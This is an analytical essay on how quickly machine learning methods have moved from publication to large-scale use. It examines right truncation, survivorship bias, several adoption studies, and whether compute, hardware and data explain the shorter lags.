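Kolmogorov–Arnold networks appeared in April 2024, and developers may still find a use for them in large models. If that happens in 2030, the lag will be six years, but a list of adoption lags compiled in 2026 can't include it. The list can include Muon, which appeared in October 2024 and was in large-scale use nine months later. Omitting recent methods that are adopted slowly is called right truncation, and it can make lags seem to shrink even when they haven't.

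### A false trend in numbers

Suppose that methods from every year have the same lags. After publication, 20% reach large-scale use in one year, 30% in three years, 30% in six and 20% in ten. The true average is

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.9 years

Someone who collects all the adopted methods in 2026 gets a different picture:

| Published | Years observed | Lags that can appear | Average observed lag |
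|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 1, 3, 6 and 10 years | 4.9 years |
| 2019 | 7 | 1, 3 and 6 years | 3.6 years |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 and 3 years | 2.2 years |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 year | 1.0 year |

Only half of the methods published in 2022 have been adopted so far, and their average lag is (0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) / 0.5 = 2.2 years. Between 2019 and 2024, the observed average falls by about 23% a year, even though every year's methods spread at the same speed.

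Right truncation also affects the comparison with the years before 2012. Convolutional networks took 23 years to reach large-scale use. Methods published in 2015 cannot yet have known lags of more than 12 years, so any that will take 23 years currently look like failures.

### Two ways to correct for it

The simplest correction is to give every method the same amount of time. For each publication year, one calculates the share of all methods that reached large-scale use within, say, three years, instead of averaging lags. In the example, this share is 50% for 2014, 2019 and 2022, so the false trend disappears. Methods published in 2024 can't be included until 2027, when three years will have passed.

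The other correction keeps the lags but changes how a statistical model scores them. Let f(t) be the probability of a lag of t years, and F(w) the probability of a lag of at most w years. A method that has been public for w years can be on the list only if its lag is no longer than w. Its contribution to the likelihood, the number that the analyst maximizes to find the best-fitting lags, is therefore

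f(t) / F(w)

For a 2022 method adopted after one year, this is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and for one adopted after three years it is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. These values match the data, in which 40% of the adopted 2022 methods took one year and 60% took three. Unchanged lags therefore fit the data exactly, and the analyst has no reason to infer a speed-up.

This correction depends on the assumption that the long lags seen in earlier years still exist. The 2022 data would look the same if lags really had shortened, with 40% of methods taking one year, 60% taking three and none taking longer. Counting within a fixed window does distinguish the two cases, because after three years 50% of all methods would be in use if long lags still exist and 100% if they don't. But it requires a list of every method published, including those nobody adopted, and such lists hardly exist.

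### The methods that nobody adopted

Leaving out the failures causes survivorship bias. Suppose researchers publish 100 methods a year and developers eventually adopt ten of them, with the lags above. The average lag of the ten is still 4.9 years, but only 5% of all the methods are in use after three years, and the typical method is never used.

In *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020) used software to extract 171,677 method names from 122,446 AI papers published between 2005 and 2019. Only 5,118 methods, or 3%, had both been proposed in one of these papers and explicitly cited more than once. This isn't an adoption rate, because many of the other names are variants of each other or refer to methods proposed in papers outside the collection.

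If the failure rate stays constant, survivorship bias makes adoption look too easy in every period but creates no trend. It can create one if people remember old and new methods for different reasons. Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTMs are famous because much of the current field grew out of them, and accounts of their history include the long wait before they were widely used. Methods that spread quickly in the 1990s or 2000s and later fell out of use are rarely cited as examples.

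One possible early example of a short lag is latent Dirichlet allocation, a way of finding topics in a collection of texts, published in 2003. According to Yao and colleagues, AI researchers used it widely from 2005 to 2015, before deep learning displaced it. Their software did not distinguish it from linear discriminant analysis, a much older method with the same initials, so the 2005 date could be a little early. Wide use in research papers is also easier to reach than use in a product with millions of users. Even so, a lag of a few years was evidently possible well before AlexNet.

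### Thirty-six innovations in two models

A catalogue of everything that went into a particular model is larger and less selective than a list of famous methods. Barnett dated 36 innovations behind the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They range from warp specialization, a way of dividing work inside a GPU, from February 2014, to a training technique that DeepSeek published with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Of the 36, 21 date from 2022 or later.

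It is tempting to conclude that new ideas now reach large models within two or three years. But the age of an innovation in a given model is simply

age = release date of the model − publication date of the innovation

When Llama 3.1 was released in July 2024, the transformer was 85 months old and grouped-query attention, a change to the attention layer published in May 2023, was 14 months old. Because an innovation published a month later is always a month younger at a given model's release, a graph of age against publication date would be a straight downward line for any model from any period, whether adoption was speeding up or slowing down.

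Finding a trend would require similar catalogues for models released in different years. The neural version of Google Translate, from September 2016, gives a rough comparison. Its LSTM layers were 19 years old, but its attention method, optimizer and residual connections were at most two years old. So a large system from 2016 could also consist mostly of recent ideas.

A better use of Barnett's dates is to look up when each innovation first appeared in any large model. Six changes to the transformer or its training have reasonably clear histories:

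- **RMSNorm** rescales a layer's activations by dividing them by their root mean square. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean. For activations of 1 and 7, the root mean square is 5, and RMSNorm turns them into 0.2 and 1.4.
- **SwiGLU** adds a gate to the feed-forward network. The network computes two lists of numbers from the same input, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the two entry by entry.
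- **Rotary position embedding** encodes word order by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its position, so the effect of position on a score depends only on the distance between the two tokens.
- **Grouped-query attention** lets several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model writes.
- **Multi-token prediction** trains the model to predict several of the following tokens at each position instead of only the next one.
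- **Multi-head latent attention** stores a short compressed list for each token, from which the layer reconstructs the keys and values.

We calculated the lags in this table from the publication dates Barnett gives and the dates of the papers that introduced the models. The catalogue ends with DeepSeek-V3, so the last column gives the longest lag each innovation could have had and still been included.

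| Innovation | First public description | First large-scale use | Lag in months | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 | 62 |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 | 58 |
| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 | 46 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | 19 |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 | 8 |
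| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 | 7 |

The average lag falls from 22 months for the first three to about six months for the last three. But both innovations from 2024 have the longest lag that the catalogue allows. Another method published in April 2024 that took 26 months, as RMSNorm and SwiGLU did, would reach large-scale use in June 2026, long after Barnett finished counting. The numbers for 2024 would therefore look the same whether or not adoption became faster.

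Several of the dates are also uncertain. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later, so RMSNorm was in use at large scale after about 13 months, although outsiders couldn't know this at the time. Barnett's date for rotary position embedding is two months before the preprint came out in April 2021. Llama 2 used about a third as much compute as PaLM, and it counts as large only by the generous standard also used for LLaMA.

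The two-month lag for grouped-query attention may be misleading. According to Meta's documentation, it trained the Llama 2 models between January and July 2023, so the project was under way before the preprint appeared. The method is also a compromise between ordinary attention and multi-query attention, a 2019 design in which all heads share a single set of keys and values. Google used multi-query attention in PaLM 29 months after it was published. As with RLHF and DPO, the refinement reached large-scale use within months of publication, while the original idea took years.

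In-house inventions shorten the recent lags further. Barnett notes that developers tend to cite their own work, and that DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2024. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction appeared in the same paper as the model, so its lag is zero by definition. Meta's scaling laws for Llama 3 also appeared on the same day as the model. Developers could have adopted their own inventions just as quickly in earlier years, but the catalogue is built around two models from 2024, so the in-house inventions it includes are mostly those models' own.

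### How quickly scientists move from one language model to the next

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) is the largest study that tracks the use of individual AI systems over time. It follows scientists' use of 62 language models in their research through 108,514 papers that cite the models. The time from a model's release to its peak use in science was 27% shorter with each later release year.

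Most citations only mention a model as background. Trišović counted a paper as a user only if the cited model helped to produce its results, for example by classifying documents or extracting data. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each citation as background or use based on the surrounding sentences. Compared with labels assigned by hand, it wrongly classified 6.0% of the background sentences as use and correctly identified 57.6% of the sentences that described use. This left 22,504 papers counted as users.

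Missing many of the users matters less than it seems, because the study compares each model only with its own best year. For each model, Trišović fitted a curve to the yearly number of papers c, as a share of the highest year, at age τ:

c = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²

If β₂ is negative, the curve rises, peaks and falls, with the peak at τ = −β₁ / (2β₂). For the models of 2023 taken together, β₁ is 1.38 and β₂ is −0.45, so the peak is at 1.38 / 0.90 = 1.5 years. A second regression predicted the logarithm of each model's time to peak from its release year. The slope was −0.318, and e^(−0.318) is 0.728, which gives the 27% reduction per year. The time a model spent above half of its peak use also shrank, by about 22% a year.

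A model whose use is still growing has no peak yet, so the study leaves it out. This could create the same false trend as in the worked example. Models released in 2019 had seven years to peak before the data ended in 2025, while those released in 2023 had three. The last column of this table adds the peak age to the release year.

| Released | Years observed | Age at peak use | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
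| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 years | start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | spring 2023 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 years | end of 2023 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 years | start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 years | middle of 2024 |

In every row, the peak comes after 50 to 58% of the observed years. The observation period shrinks by 19% per release year, close to the 22% decline in the table's peak ages. This is a reason to suspect the trend, though it doesn't prove that the trend is false.

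The strongest evidence that the shortening is at least partly real is how few models the study had to exclude. Only three were still rising, and four more had no peak in the observed period. If the 2022 models had followed the same course as the 2019 models, they would have peaked after four years, and most would still have been rising at the end of 2025. Only one of the 16 was still rising then, so researchers did move on from the newer models sooner.

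The size of the effect is less certain. When Trišović repeated the calculation using only models that had been observable for at least three years, the yearly reduction fell from 27.2% to 23.5%. With a minimum of four years, it fell to 17.9%. She argues that a trend caused by the limited observation period would have fallen to near zero. But in the worked example, where lags never change, leaving out the methods of 2024 only lowers the false decline from 23% to 15% a year, because the remaining groups have still been observed for unequal lengths of time. A fairer test would use only data from each model's first four years.

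Two other features of the data could make the newest models appear to peak too soon. First, the sample includes only models with at least three years of recorded use, so a model from 2023 qualified only if scientists began using it in its first year, whereas a model from 2019 could start slowly and still qualify. Second, the citation data come from February 2026, when the database may not yet have included some papers from late 2025. That would produce a small drop in 2025 for every model, but the drop would have a large influence on the 2023 group because it has only three yearly points. Trišović advises caution with this group for the same reason.

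Most of the other checks in the appendix support the finding. A more flexible curve gave peak ages of 4.3, 3.4, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.5 years, close to the original ones. The reduction was 26.9% a year with only one model from each family, so that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 count once, and 30% after adjusting for the number of parameters. It was 33% for models with at least 10 billion parameters and 26% for smaller ones. For encoder models such as BERT it was 18% and not statistically significant, probably because nearly all of them date from before 2020.

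These checks don't address the possibility that a single wave of replacements ended the rise of older and newer models alike. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and many much stronger models followed. Models released over more than four years all peaked within about 18 months, between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. If one wave caused those peaks, the older models would have longer times to peak simply because they came out earlier, much as older innovations were necessarily older when Llama 3 used them. If all the peaks had fallen on one date, the time to peak would have dropped by four years between the 2019 and 2023 groups. It dropped by two and a half, so one wave can't explain the entire pattern unless it took some time to pass. Five groups are too few to distinguish such a wave from a steady acceleration.

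Above all, the study measures the use of models rather than methods. A scientist who replaces LLaMA with Llama 2 changes models but keeps the transformer, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary position embedding. Time to peak also depends on when a better model comes along, while an adoption lag ends as soon as someone uses the method at large scale. Frequent model releases could therefore shorten the time to peak even if new methods took as long as ever to reach large-scale use.

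### Citations, datasets and the spread of AI in science

Studies of methods or research papers come closer to the question but measure weaker kinds of adoption. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the average time for an AI paper to collect 25 citations fell from about 1,150 days to about 700, with the steepest decline between 2010 and 2019. Recent papers that will need 1,500 days haven't reached 25 citations yet, so their absence can shorten the later averages (right truncation). The number of AI papers also grew enormously, and each cites dozens of others, so reaching 25 citations became easier even for methods that spread no further within the field.

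The 2020 study of 122,446 papers partly avoids truncation by using fixed periods. For the methods proposed in each year, Yao and colleagues counted the datasets to which papers applied them in the same year, within one year and within two years, and divided by the number of methods. This rate rose over time. In their example, researchers applied the transformer to far more datasets within two years than they did large margin nearest neighbour, a classification method from 2005.

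However, the calculation included only methods with more than one explicit citation. A method from 2006 had 13 years to be cited a second time, while one from 2018 had little more than a year. The recent group therefore contains mostly methods that caught on immediately, and its average is too high. People also had more datasets to try by 2019. The illustration adds little, because it compares one of the field's most successful methods with a moderately successful one.

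*This Time Is Different* (2026) looks at the use of AI across all the sciences, in 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024. It fits the yearly number of papers with

papers in year t = a · bᵗ

and finds growth of 33 to 69% a year for generative AI, 19 to 21% for natural language processing and 13 to 18% for deep learning. At these rates, the number of papers doubles every 1.3 to 2.4 years for generative AI and every four to six years for deep learning.

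These growth rates don't measure how long a topic took to start growing. They also cover different periods, with the curves for generative AI starting between 2010 and 2018 and the other two between 1995 and 2005. A new topic with few papers can double more easily than an old one. The term "neural networks" alone accounts for 95% of the deep learning papers, so the study compares young ideas with a phrase that was already decades old.

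The rise of ChatGPT doesn't explain most of the 113,450 generative AI papers. The study classifies 84,367 of them as being about algorithms such as the transformer and only 16,674 as being about finished tools. The study shows convincingly that generative AI spread across science faster than the earlier waves did over the periods chosen, but not that the time from inventing a method to using it at large scale became shorter.

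### Falling lags in other technologies

Adoption lags have been falling for two centuries in technologies unrelated to machine learning, so any shortening in machine learning may be part of a general trend. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, including railways, telephones and personal computers, in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average at 47 years and found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950.

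The economists inferred these dates from the shape of each country's growth curve, because records of first use are often missing. Use of a technology grows quickly at first and then levels off, so a curve that is still flattening rapidly suggests recent adoption. The method gave plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs. For most of the others, it placed adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

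The trend is too slow to account for what happened in machine learning. Convolutional networks, published in 1989, took 23 years to reach large-scale use. Batch normalization appeared 26 years after them, so a reduction of 4.3 years per decade would have shortened its lag by 11 years, to about 12, but the actual lag was ten months. The comparison is rough because the trend is based on the spread of machines to entire countries, while the machine learning lags measure the first use of a method by one company.

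Right truncation affects these data too. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten yearly observations by 2003, which excluded countries that were late to adopt the newest technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lags range from 117 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, to two years for 4G mobile networks, introduced in 2009. Solar cells took 56 years from 1954, and a technology from 2009 with the same lag would not be in the data until 2065.

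Fink and colleagues also report that lags fell by 0.9% per year of invention before 1990 and by 5.7% per year afterwards. The later figure rests on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. A phone company that runs a 3G network already has customers, masts and radio licences, so 4G is more like DPO or grouped-query attention, which improve existing systems, than like the first telephone. Comparing 4G with spindles and railways mixes such improvements with systems that countries had to build from nothing.

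### Whether a trend since 2012 remains

The same distinction matters for machine learning methods. The table lists the methods by date of publication and includes the three that never reached large language models. "Part" means that developers could add the method to a system they already had, and "system" means that they had to rebuild much of it. These labels are a matter of judgment, and Muon in particular could have either one. The last column gives the longest lag that could have been observed by December 2026.

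| Method | Published | First large-scale use | Lag in months | Type | Longest observable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | September 2014 | September 2016 | 24 | Part | 147 |
| Adam | December 2014 | September 2016 | 21 | Part | 144 |
| Batch normalization | February 2015 | December 2015 | 10 | Part | 142 |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | September 2016 | 9.5 | Part | 132 |
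| Sparse mixture of experts | January 2017 | December 2021 | 59 | System | 119 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | October 2019 | 28 | System | 114 |
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2022 | 55 | System | 114 |
| PPO | July 2017 | April 2019 | 21 | Part | 113 |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | none | over 110 | System | 110 |
| Neural ODEs | June 2018 | none | over 102 | System | 102 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | December 2021 | 26 | Part | 86 |
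| SwiGLU | February 2020 | April 2022 | 26 | Part | 82 |
| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | April 2022 | 14 | Part | 70 |
| State-space layers (S4) | October 2021 | July 2026 | 57 | System | 62 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | February 2023 | 9 | Part | 55 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | July 2023 | 2 | Part | 43 |
| DPO | May 2023 | July 2024 | 14 | Part | 43 |
| GRPO | February 2024 | January 2025 | 11 | Part | 34 |
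| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | April 2024 | none | over 32 | System | 32 |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | December 2024 | 8 | Part | 32 |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 | Part | 31 |
| Muon | October 2024 | July 2025 | 9 | Part | 26 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | July 2026 | 9 | Part | 14 |

The lag has shortened since the decades before 2012, at least for these cases, even when every method is given the same nine years to reach large-scale use. Of the nine newer methods that have been public for at least that long, eight reached large-scale use within nine years. Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTMs did not, unless one counts the banks' cheque readers. But these three older methods are famous partly because they took so long to be widely used, so the true difference is probably smaller than the gap between zero out of three and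 eight out of nine.

In the table, the lag for methods that required a new system did not shorten after 2012. The three published in 2017 and later adopted took 28, 55 and 59 months, and state-space layers, published in 2021, took 57. The table can't show whether such methods have been adopted faster since then, because one published after May 2022 with RLHF's lag of 55 months would not have reached large-scale use by December 2026.

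Parts do seem to be reaching large-scale use sooner. The median lag is 21 months for parts published from 2014 to 2017, 26 months for those from 2019 to 2021, and nine months for those from 2022 on. Right truncation can't fully explain this, because all the recent parts except Kimi Delta Attention have been public for at least 26 months, long enough for a 21-month lag to show up.

The choice of cases could explain much of why recent lags look so short. Grouped-query attention, multi-token prediction and multi-head latent attention come from a catalogue that closed in December 2024, so it could record only short lags for them. The companies that first used GRPO and Kimi Delta Attention at large scale had also invented them. None of the remaining three methods, FlashAttention, DPO and Muon, reached large-scale use much faster than batch normalization or residual connections did in 2015.

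The longer lags of earlier components also depend on a few launch dates. Adam's lag ended with its use in Google Translate, and those of SwiGLU and rotary position embedding ended with PaLM. When large models come out more often, the next one arrives sooner after a new component is published, so the lag is shorter even if developers take just as long to decide to use it.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that lags declined steadily between 2012 and 2026. The fastest-adopted methods of the 2020s took about as long to reach large-scale use as those of 2015, apart from grouped-query attention, whose two-month lag is doubtful. The typical method may be adopted somewhat faster than before. A better test would take every method proposed at the main conferences in 2015, 2019 and 2023, including the failures, and count how many were in large-scale use three years later, which is now possible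 even for the 2023 methods.

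## Whether abundant compute and data explain the change

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTMs took decades to reach large-scale use, while the methods published since 2014 and later adopted took at most five years. The usual explanation is that a method may work well only above a certain amount of training compute, so nobody can use it at large scale until that much compute is affordable. The wait is shorter if compute grows faster, or if the method needs little more compute than companies already have available.

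### The wait as a formula

For such a method, the wait is

lag in years = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth)

Here "needed" is the amount of compute at which the method becomes worth using, "available" is the most compute a developer can use when the method is published, and "yearly growth" is the factor by which available compute rises each year. If a developer can already use the needed amount, the wait is zero.

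For convolutional networks, AlexNet gives the needed amount. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which puts AlexNet at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fastest supercomputers of 1989 could do roughly a billion operations a second, so a ten-hour run came to 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 1/14,000 of what AlexNet needed. Training compute then doubled every 20 months, which is 1.52-fold growth a year:

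lag = log(14,000) / log(1.52) ≈ 23 years

Convolutional networks did take 23 years, but the estimate matches exactly only by luck, because the ten-hour run is an assumption. Assuming a 100-hour run would give 17 years, and assuming a one-hour run would give 28 years. In each case, a shortage of compute could account for most of the wait.

The same calculation does much worse for GPT-3, which needed 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much in 2017, the year of the transformer paper, and the compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year:

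lag = log(2) / log(4.1) ≈ 0.5 years

The actual lag was 35 months, so a shortage of compute explains only about six of them.

Faster growth in training compute can't by itself explain why the time from publication to large-scale use fell from decades to months. Epoch AI found that the doubling time for training compute dropped from about 20 months to six, which would shorten a 23-year wait for enough compute to seven years. For the largest runs, mostly at big companies, the doubling time was about ten months, which would shorten the same wait to eleven and a half years. Batch normalization reached large-scale use in ten months. If compute grows fourfold a year, a method can become practical in that time only if it initially needs no more than 3.2 times the available compute.

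The compute explanation therefore depends mainly on existing hardware being sufficient, or nearly so, for recent methods when they were published, as it was for many of them. In 1989, researchers had enough compute to train networks that read handwritten digits. By 2015, they had enough to train networks that could win the ImageNet contest, and a company could use the same ideas on hardware it already owned. For these methods the formula gives a wait of zero, and the actual nine or ten months were spent noticing the method, writing the code and training a model.

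Abundant compute made shorter lags possible, but it doesn't explain why some lags stayed long. Alphabet had the resources for a large sparse mixture of experts in 2017, yet the first large-scale use came 59 months after the paper.

### Methods that gain more at larger scale

The formula treats the needed amount as known, but developers often learn it only by training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues studied how much a method's advantage depends on compute. They define the gain f(C) as the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method's performance at compute C, so the new method needs C / f(C).

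Suppose the old method's loss, above a floor that no model can beat, is aC^−α, and the new method's is bC^−β. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, which makes the new method scale-dependent.

In an invented case where α is 80% of β, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5. If the gain is 0.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at that scale, and researchers running a small test would reject it. The gain would be 1.3 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.2 at 10²¹ and 7.9 at 10²³.

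Gundlach and colleagues measured gains in compute efficiency by training three kinds of small language model: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and an early-style transformer that lacked four later changes, including rotary position embedding and SwiGLU. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute typical in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

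The two transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the gain from the four later changes stayed roughly constant as compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains for a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because gains multiply, they calculated each change's share of the total from the logarithm of its gain.

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
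| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The top two rows, which make up 88% of the total, both depend on scale. The second is the correction to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, which underestimated how much text large models need.

These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to runs many thousands of times larger. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so poor LSTM settings could explain part of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. Their figure is well below an earlier estimate, based on published models, of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

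If they are right, a method's value may not be clear until someone pays for a large test. A university group comparing small models in 2017 would have seen about an eightfold advantage for the transformer. That was easily enough to notice, and the transformer did spread quickly among researchers, but it gave little hint that the advantage would be several hundredfold at larger scale. Researchers might abandon a method that starts out weaker, like the one in the invented case, after the first comparison. More compute for experiments would then shorten lags both by making the method affordable and by showing earlier that it works.

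Scale dependence also makes progress in efficiency an unreliable sign of faster adoption. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of dense transformers. Developers could report rapid gains every year without adopting anything new, because a method from 2017 improves efficiency more in larger runs.

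### Compute to invent, validate and deploy

Barnett estimated how much compute the experiments used in the original papers behind the 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine took a negligible number of operations.

A method can take few operations to test but still require a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, which divides a training run's memory among many GPUs, took almost no operations, because a few training steps show whether it works. But its developers used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 teraFLOP a second, almost 600 times that of the single machine used for the original transformer.

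Compute use grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Chips became only about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, so researchers were also spending more money. The training compute of notable models grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year. The ratio of the compute used in a typical production run to that used in a typical research experiment therefore grew about 1.6-fold a year, or elevenfold in five years.

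That distance matters because a method needs more work after its original paper. Barnett's figures describe the compute needed to invent a method, and he points out that they leave out failed experiments and the later work needed to show that the method still helps in large models. A company that wants to use the method also has to validate it, train a full-size model with it, and serve that model to users.

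These amounts differed widely for Muon. Its record run in October 2024 took 24.9 minutes on eight H100s, or at most 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the chips' top speed. Moonshot's test model, Moonlight, took 8 × 10²² FLOP, at least 6,700 times as much. Kimi K2 then took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, another 37 times as much. By the formula, growing from the contest run to Kimi K2 at 4.1-fold a year would have taken almost nine years. It took nine months, because Moonshot already had enough compute for both the test and the full-size run when Muon appeared.

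Validation and other research take up most of the money spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending at three companies with the estimated cost of training the models those companies released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
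| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because they depend on assumed chip prices and on how efficiently the chips ran. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

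Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip some of this research by copying what works elsewhere. If so, they could adopt a method with less compute, and methods would spread between labs faster. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### The hardware lottery

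A method's operation count is misleading if the available chips run the method badly. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software. Her main example is the long delay before deep neural networks were widely used.

Until the 2000s, researchers mostly had CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. A CPU handles complicated instructions well but exchanges data with memory slowly. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which reach the limit on data transfer long before they use up the processor's capacity for arithmetic. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but there were too few customers to pay for repeated redesigns.

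Chipmakers developed GPUs for graphics, but the chips turned out to greatly reduce the number of processors needed to train neural networks. Hooker compares two projects that trained networks to recognize cats in images. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The formula can account for this by multiplying the available compute by the share of a chip's top speed that a method achieves. If matrix multiplication runs at 40% of top speed and a new method at 1%, the new method needs 40 times as much hardware to do the same arithmetic in the same time. That adds log(40) / log(4.1) ≈ 2.6 years to the wait at the recent growth rate of 4.1 times a year, and almost nine years at the rate before 2012.

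Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Her explanation also leaves part of the delay unexplained. She cites papers from 2004 and 2006 as early uses of GPUs for neural networks, and the later one concerns convolutional networks. Suitable hardware therefore existed at least six years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Banks had also been using convolutional networks to read cheques since 1996, so CPUs were good enough for a narrow task.

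The hardware lottery could lengthen the lag for some future methods. Hooker puts the development of a new chip at two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, so a method that needs its own chip can't match Muon's nine months. A chip also pays for itself only if its intended use lasts more than three years, so chipmakers design for methods that companies already use. *Beyond Moore's Law*, a 2025 paper on designing hardware and software together, warns that chips built for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it at once rather than writing one token at a time.

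### The age of the data

AlexNet also needed ImageNet, which became available only around 2010. Wissner-Gross, whose six examples of old algorithms serve as a baseline for slow adoption, considered data the main explanation. For each advance, he compared the age of the algorithm with the age of the key dataset.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
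| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster chess games | 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from Google Web and News | 0 |
| Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
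| GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| Atari program, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross reasons that the last ingredient to arrive probably held up the advance. From the two averages, he suggests that good datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

The reasoning is sensible, but the dates favor the conclusion because Wissner-Gross dates algorithms from early ancestors and datasets from their latest versions. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM used a recent copy of Wikipedia, which had existed for ten years. The Atari program's algorithm would be about one year old if it were dated from DeepMind's own preprint. Changing just these two entries brings the averages to 14.5 years for algorithms and 4.2 for datasets, which narrows the gap by about a third.

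Some of the datasets were also the tests that defined the advance. GoogLeNet's achievement was a low error rate on ImageNet, so it could not have come before ImageNet. Researchers also tend to build a test when they expect progress on it soon, which shortens the time between the dataset and the advance even if a lack of data was not what delayed the advance.

The comparison omits hardware. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM designed for chess, and GoogLeNet came after researchers had learned to train deep networks on GPUs. A third column for the age of the hardware might show waits as short as those for the datasets. The comparison also covers only six famous successes, so it leaves out every dataset that produced no breakthrough. It is decent evidence that an algorithm alone was seldom enough, but it only weakly supports the claim that data mattered more than compute.

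Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* applies the same idea to language models and attributes all four of their big breakthroughs to new sources of data. Some recent cases fit. Transformers became much more useful once OpenAI and Google trained them on ordinary text, and RLHF depended on comparisons people had to make by hand. But residual connections, FlashAttention and Muon needed no new kind of data and all spread within a year, while the sparse mixture of experts, which also needed none, took almost five years.

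Better data also seems to bring smaller gains than the transformer did. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the best new dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain. That comparison concerns the quality of existing text, so it can't measure the gain from the web's creation, without which GPT-3 would have been impossible.

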